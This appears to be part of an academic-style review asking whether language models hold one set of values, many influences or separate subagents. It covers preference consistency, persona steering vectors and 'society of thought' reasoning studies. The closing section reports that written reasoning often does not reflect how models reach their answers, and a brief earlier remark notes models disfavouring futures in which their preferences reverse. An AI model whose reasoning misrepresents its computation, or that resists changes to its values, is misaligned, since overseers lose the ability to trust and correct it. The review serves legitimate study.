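Two papers from 2026 give a mixed picture of how stable the rankings are. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, four large models ranked films, and their rankings correlated at about 0.85 across similar wordings. Between 3.8 and 12.7 per cent of film triples formed cycles, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice were a coin toss. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that models treated risk and return coherently but often weighted two identical investments differently when the label or position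 changed.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a harder test, with 100 "ladders" of seven outcomes, each better than the last. A coherent model that compares each rung with the same outside outcome should choose higher rungs more often. The models followed this trend overall but not from one rung to the next, which contradicted their own comparisons between the rungs. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a model that judges priced offers for someone else has a stable dollar value for each item, and found that its judgments were not consistent with one another.

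These failures count against the model having a single coherent set of values, but they aren't evidence that it contains separate agents. A tendency to choose whichever option is labelled "A" can influence the model's choices even if no part of the model cares about the letter.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, explain some of the inconsistency by supposing that a model has several rankings. Suppose it draws one of these at random for each question:

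- A, then B, then C;
- B, then C, then A;
- C, then A, then B.

If a system follows one of three rankings at random, each equally often (A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B), it will choose A over B two times in three, and likewise B over C and C over A. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a cycle. A single ranking with the same amount of random error for every item can't produce this cycle, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as it beats B.

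Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models which of two jokes is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope lasts longer. Every model broke the rule of transitivity on every task they analysed, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete.

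A model can break that rule and still fit Mazeika and colleagues' formula, because the formula lets the spread differ between outcomes. If C has a very large spread, the model can choose A over B almost every time but A over C only three times in four, even though A ranks above both. The formula can't produce a true cycle like GPT-OSS's, however. The two studies may well be compatible, since one ranking can predict most of a model's choices even if the choices it gets wrong follow a pattern.

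A mixture of rankings predicted held-back choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. Fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on the moral dilemmas took the equivalent of almost five equally weighted rankings. Gemma 4 31B's took only one, but its choices about jokes took about three. Chawla and colleagues compare a model to a "parliament of thoughts", but claim only that it behaves *as if* it had these rankings. Even taken literally, their formula includes no debate, because it picks one ranking at random for each answer, as in Ngo's random ballot, and no ranking ever adjusts to another.

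The factual tasks are the best reason not to treat the rankings as agents. Describing OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations also took almost five rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third of 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, but this is no reason to think that an agent within the model favors Denver. Chawla and colleagues attribute multiple rankings to confusion when the question is factual and to a plurality of values when it is moral. This may be correct, but the choices alone can't distinguish the two. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking at models' activations or the text of their reasoning.

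### Directions for a personality

Research on personas works with activations directly. *PERSONA* (2026) uses a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as agreeableness, and then to suppress it. They average the activations in each case and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations, and they can push the model along it as it writes:

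h ← h + αv

Here h is the model's activation at one layer and α sets how strongly the directions shift it. *PERSONA* extracts ten such directions, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions, and combines them by addition. It treats the directions as perpendicular, so that moving along one leaves the model's position on the others unchanged. Later layers can still mix the traits, so independent directions don't guarantee independent effects on behaviour.

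*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the method to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the reply meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They chose the twentieth of the model's 28 layers because changes there had stable, interpretable effects.

Finding a direction proves little by itself, because anyone can get one by subtracting the average for replies about dogs from the average for replies about cats. The evidence that a direction matters comes from how a model's replies change when researchers push along it. Even then, a direction is more like a setting that can be turned up or down than a subagent. Every reply, including a selfish one, lies somewhere along the altruism direction, which has no beliefs about the game and no interests that could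 conflict with another direction's. Lee and colleagues' Luigi and Waluigi, by contrast, each assign a probability to every possible outcome. A direction that makes replies more hostile could exist in a model that contains no such character, so this work better supports the view that a model has many influences than the view that it has separate subagents.

### Predictions that could tell them apart

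The three descriptions often fit the same behaviour, but they differ in what they lead us to expect when something changes:

| Description | In a new situation | During further training | After someone removes a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of values | The same ranking predicts the choice | Related preferences change together | No single goal disappears alone |
| Many influences | The choice depends on which influences the situation activates | Training strengthens whatever was active before a reward | One tendency weakens and the others continue |
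| Many agents | Parts try to keep their rivals from taking control | Parts avoid experiences that would strengthen their rivals | The other parts change how they deal with each other |

Researchers have most often tested new situations. A single ranking of outcomes predicts a model's choices well for new pairs of outcomes, but less well when the model can answer freely. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they ranked highest only a little over 60 per cent of the time. In the maze, the network's choices depended on the layout, as we would expect if many influences shaped them, but a single ranking could also explain this if cheese had less value when it was further away.

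There is less evidence about further training. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens, and its agreement with them on questions held back from training rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But those questions were mostly new pairings of outcomes from the training questions, so the model could have learned a separate score for each outcome. It also became less politically biased, which suggests a broader change. In a separate test, larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Udell's shards would presumably do the same, but so would a single agent that wanted to keep its values. None of these studies checked whether one part of a model steers it away from training that would strengthen another part.

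Subtracting the cheese difference is the closest thing to a test of removal. The network kept navigating afterwards, often towards the corner, as we would expect if many influences guided it. The key-collecting network fits this account less well, because it had no separate part for each goal.

An experiment based on one of Udell's examples could test for agents more directly. He describes a man who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. On his account, a coalition of shards keeps the man away from bars so that nothing activates his alcoholic shard. Suppose someone removed that shard and the others could tell it was gone. If they had been avoiding bars on purpose, they should let him meet his friends in one that same evening. If the avoidance is only a learned habit, it should continue until new experience weakens it. Researchers could train a network to have a similar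 conflict, remove the influence that corresponds to the alcoholic shard, and observe the network's behaviour before any further training.

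## Several voices in the reasoning of language models

A language model's writing might seem a more direct place to look for separate agents. Developers now train many models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning models often write as if several people were arguing. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, think this is part of why such models do so well. Their phrase recalls Minsky's society of mind, but they define a "society of thought" as text that simulates a social exchange among several perspectives. This definition covers only the text and leaves open what produces it.

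For example, when the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", its reasoning included a suggestion to add "deep-seated", followed by an objection that the original contained no such idea. Later it chose "hurled" because "cast" can sound weaker than "flung". DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, produced suggestions with hardly any of this back-and-forth.

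### Counting the voices

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems, from simple logic to graduate-level science, to DeepSeek-R1, to another reasoning model called QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models trained to follow instructions. Each reasoning model has a close relative among the ordinary ones, built from the same base model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as a judge and counted four behaviours in each piece of reasoning. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each reasoning model did something at least twice on a problem than its relative did, after an adjustment for the length of the reasoning:

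| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Setting perspectives in conflict | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| Reconciling them | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The adjustment for length matters because longer reasoning has more room for every behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.2 conflicts per problem and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.5, but after the adjustment R1's lead is small enough that it could be due to chance. Conflict is the behaviour that most suggests separate parties, so this weakens the case that R1's reasoning contains them, though QwQ-32B's lead is still large.

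The judge's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's, averaging 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But this only shows that the model and the human applied the definitions similarly. By those definitions, "Wait, that can't be right" is a conflict of perspectives. The judge's instructions for counting perspectives listed words like "but" and "wait", and a switch from calculating to checking, as signs of a new one. By this standard, a person who checks her own addition would have two perspectives. In R1's reasoning about a chemistry problem, the judge identified five voices, but it also recorded five conflicts within a single turn by one of them.

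Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of public debates with the speakers' names removed. It estimated the number of speakers well, and when there were two, it assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right speaker. But every debate had at least two participants, so the test doesn't measure how often the judge would find several voices in one person's rough work.

The judge also looked for twelve roles that psychologists use to describe small groups. The reasoning models agreed, disagreed and expressed uncertainty far more often than the ordinary ones. But they almost never did anything classed as solidarity or antagonism, such as raising or lowering someone else's status. A person working alone can doubt or disagree with her own earlier steps but has no one else to praise or put down, so this pattern looks more like one person checking her work than like a group.

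### Turning up surprise

Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation improves reasoning or merely accompanies it by changing the activations of a smaller model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features that are easier to interpret. One feature responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and about two thirds of the passages that activate it are conversational. They added this feature to the model's activations, much as others steer a model with a persona direction.

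The model then played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. Adding it also made all four conversational behaviours more frequent and led the model to check its results against the target almost six more times per puzzle.

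The feature clearly affects how well the model reasons, but the extra checking could explain the improvement without the voices. In one example, the model has to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it uses 2.5 and 1.5, which aren't among its numbers, and gives a wrong answer. With steering, it tries one combination after another and several times finds that it doesn't have the 3 it needs, before finding (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). It then checks that it has used each number once. The steered text is much longer and full of "wait", but it reads like one persistent person writing as "I".

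Kim and colleagues also compared other features and found that randomly chosen conversational ones improved accuracy by about four points more than randomly chosen non-conversational ones, so conversation seems to have some connection with success. However, the LessWrong post *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that the dialogue and the better reasoning could both result from some other process that the feature sets off.

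Steering also activated a wider range of features that another model had labelled as related to personality or expertise. Kim and colleagues take this as further evidence of diverse perspectives, but the labels are unreliable. One feature appears in both of their lists with identical figures, described once as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" and once as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties". The second description is much more plausible because the model was solving arithmetic puzzles.

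### Training on dialogue

In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, on Countdown, rewarding it for correct answers and, to a lesser extent, for using the right format. Over 250 rounds of training, its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent. It also asked and answered more questions and wrote more conflicts between perspectives, although they rewarded neither. By round 120 it was writing "we". Shifts of perspective became more common until about round 160, then less common as the model began to find answers with fewer attempts.

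The researchers then repeated the training with models that had first learned from 500 worked examples. Some models saw dialogues between two to four characters, and others saw the same problems solved by a single voice. After 40 rounds, the models had reached these accuracies:

| Earlier training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Single-voice solutions | 28% |
| Dialogues | 38% |

Single-voice examples therefore produced 22 of the 32 points that dialogue added, and the two groups eventually reached similar accuracy. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was larger and lasted longer. After 150 rounds, the model trained on dialogues solved 40 per cent of the puzzles, while the one trained on single-voice solutions solved about 18 per cent.

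The dialogues differed from the single-voice solutions in content as well as in number of speakers. In one, two characters look for a pair of numbers, and the first rules out 2 and 7 in the mistaken belief that they share a factor. The second objects, and the first admits the mistake. The single-voice solution to the same problem accepts 2 and 7 straight away, so only the dialogue gives a model an example of recovering from an error. To separate the effect of multiple voices from the effect of seeing errors corrected, the researchers would have needed a third set of examples in which a single voice makes the same mistakes and corrects them.

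Models that had learned from dialogues about arithmetic were also faster at learning to identify false political claims. But Kim and colleagues compared them only with models that had no earlier training, so single-voice examples might have helped as well.

### Three ways to understand the voices

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. Two of them make a stronger claim in an essay with a third writer, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). They write that a "community conversation" takes place inside a reasoning model and "causally accounts for" its advantage on hard problems. In the original study's statistical analysis, social behaviours account for only about a fifth of that advantage. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments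 yet.

A single system may write all the parts, as a novelist does. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human conversation, so they can easily produce a cautious character and a bold one. If so, the characters don't explain the model's reasoning, because the model must already be able to reason to write a critic who spots a real mistake. Sotala similarly explained a therapy client's talking fox by the client's general ability to imagine other people.

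The voices could also belong to lasting subagents, each with its own aims, which would explain why they disagree. But a subagent that can find an error in a chemical synthesis already has the ability we wanted to explain, so it would be a homunculus in a theory of reasoning.

The voices may instead be a useful style of checking. When a model writes "wait" and rechecks its last step, it sometimes finds a mistake and reaches a correct answer. The reward then strengthens the habit, just as relief from discomfort strengthened the "confuser" in Sotala's example. This explains why such phrases become more common when researchers reward only accuracy, without assuming any characters in the model. It doesn't explain how the model detects the mistake.

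The training gives some reason to doubt that the voices are separate agents. The reward applied to the whole text and depended on its final answer and format. Unlike the food and water modules in Dulberg and colleagues' simulation, the voices had no rewards of their own, so none could gain at another's expense. Reconciliation also hardly increased during Qwen's training, which suggests that the model tried one approach after another without combining them, let alone bargaining.

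Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DialogueReason*, call one of the same models, QwQ-32B, "monologue-style" and treat its frequent use of "wait" as a sign that it can't keep to one line of thought. Its accuracy on competition problems fell from 74 per cent when it got them one at a time to 27 per cent when they put ten into a single prompt. They then trained it to write explicit dialogues between agents, which improved its results on these combined questions. They agree with Kim and colleagues that dialogue helps, but they don't think QwQ-32B was already using it.

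A better test would be whether a voice keeps its aims from one problem to the next. Kim and colleagues' judge starts afresh on each problem, so we can't tell from the study whether the sceptical voice in the chemistry problem is related to a sceptical voice elsewhere. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* lists this as an open question. Finding another sceptic wouldn't be enough to settle it, because a habit of checking would also show up in many problems.

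If the chemistry sceptic really has a preference for cautious conclusions, it should also argue for caution in an investment problem, and keep doing so when caution leads to wrong answers. If it is a character invented for the occasion, it should be easy to replace by asking for a reckless one. If its "scepticism" is only a habit of checking, it should favour whichever conclusion survives the check, cautious or not.

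Researchers could also rewrite a dialogue as a monologue with the same attempts, errors and corrections. If a model reasons and learns equally well with either, the separate speakers contribute nothing. If the dialogue still works better, the model may benefit from imagining different people, but this wouldn't show that those people exist as subagents. We would also want evidence that each voice has information or goals that the others lack, as participants in a real debate do. In a model's reasoning, the same network writes every line and can draw on everything it has written so far.

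### Whether the writing reflects the computation

All these arguments use what a model writes as evidence of how it reaches its answer, but a model can reach its answer in a different way from the one it writes down. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of written reasoning matters. They stopped a model after each step, let it finish from there 50 times, and recorded how often it arrived at its original answer. They counted a step as mattering if including it changed that proportion.

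In one geometry problem, the model suggests that it may have misread the set-up, and later that it may have put point A in the wrong place. Both steps begin with "Alternatively", which Kim and colleagues instructed their judge to treat as a possible sign of a new perspective. The first step made no difference, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. A reader couldn't easily have told which step mattered. When Du and colleagues asked other models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, even the best scored far below the limit set by noise in the measurements.

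Sometimes no step in a model's written reasoning matters to its answer. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model stories about moral conflicts and asked who was in the wrong. At least one step mattered in 58 per cent of its responses without a hint, but in only 15 per cent when the prompt suggested an answer. The model still wrote out its reasoning when given a hint, but the hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began.

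Larger models also keep reasoning after they have an answer. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues trained probes to read the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and another large model. On easy questions of fact, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader of the text could. An argument between voices at that stage can't decide the answer.

But the voices are connected to how the model reaches its answer. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and "aha" moments almost always occur in responses where the probes also detect a large change in the answer the model favours. Du and colleagues found that in correct solutions, the steps that deal with uncertainty are among the most likely to matter. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) finds that models' internal states and their writing change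 in more similar ways over a piece of reasoning when that reasoning is faithful.

A written "wait" is often good evidence that the model has changed course, but much weaker evidence of a second agent, since one mathematician can fill a notebook with crossed-out lines and objections. A single voice also doesn't prove that only one process is running. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models often follow several lines of reasoning in parallel while writing one step after another, and they can solve some complex problems while writing only dots.
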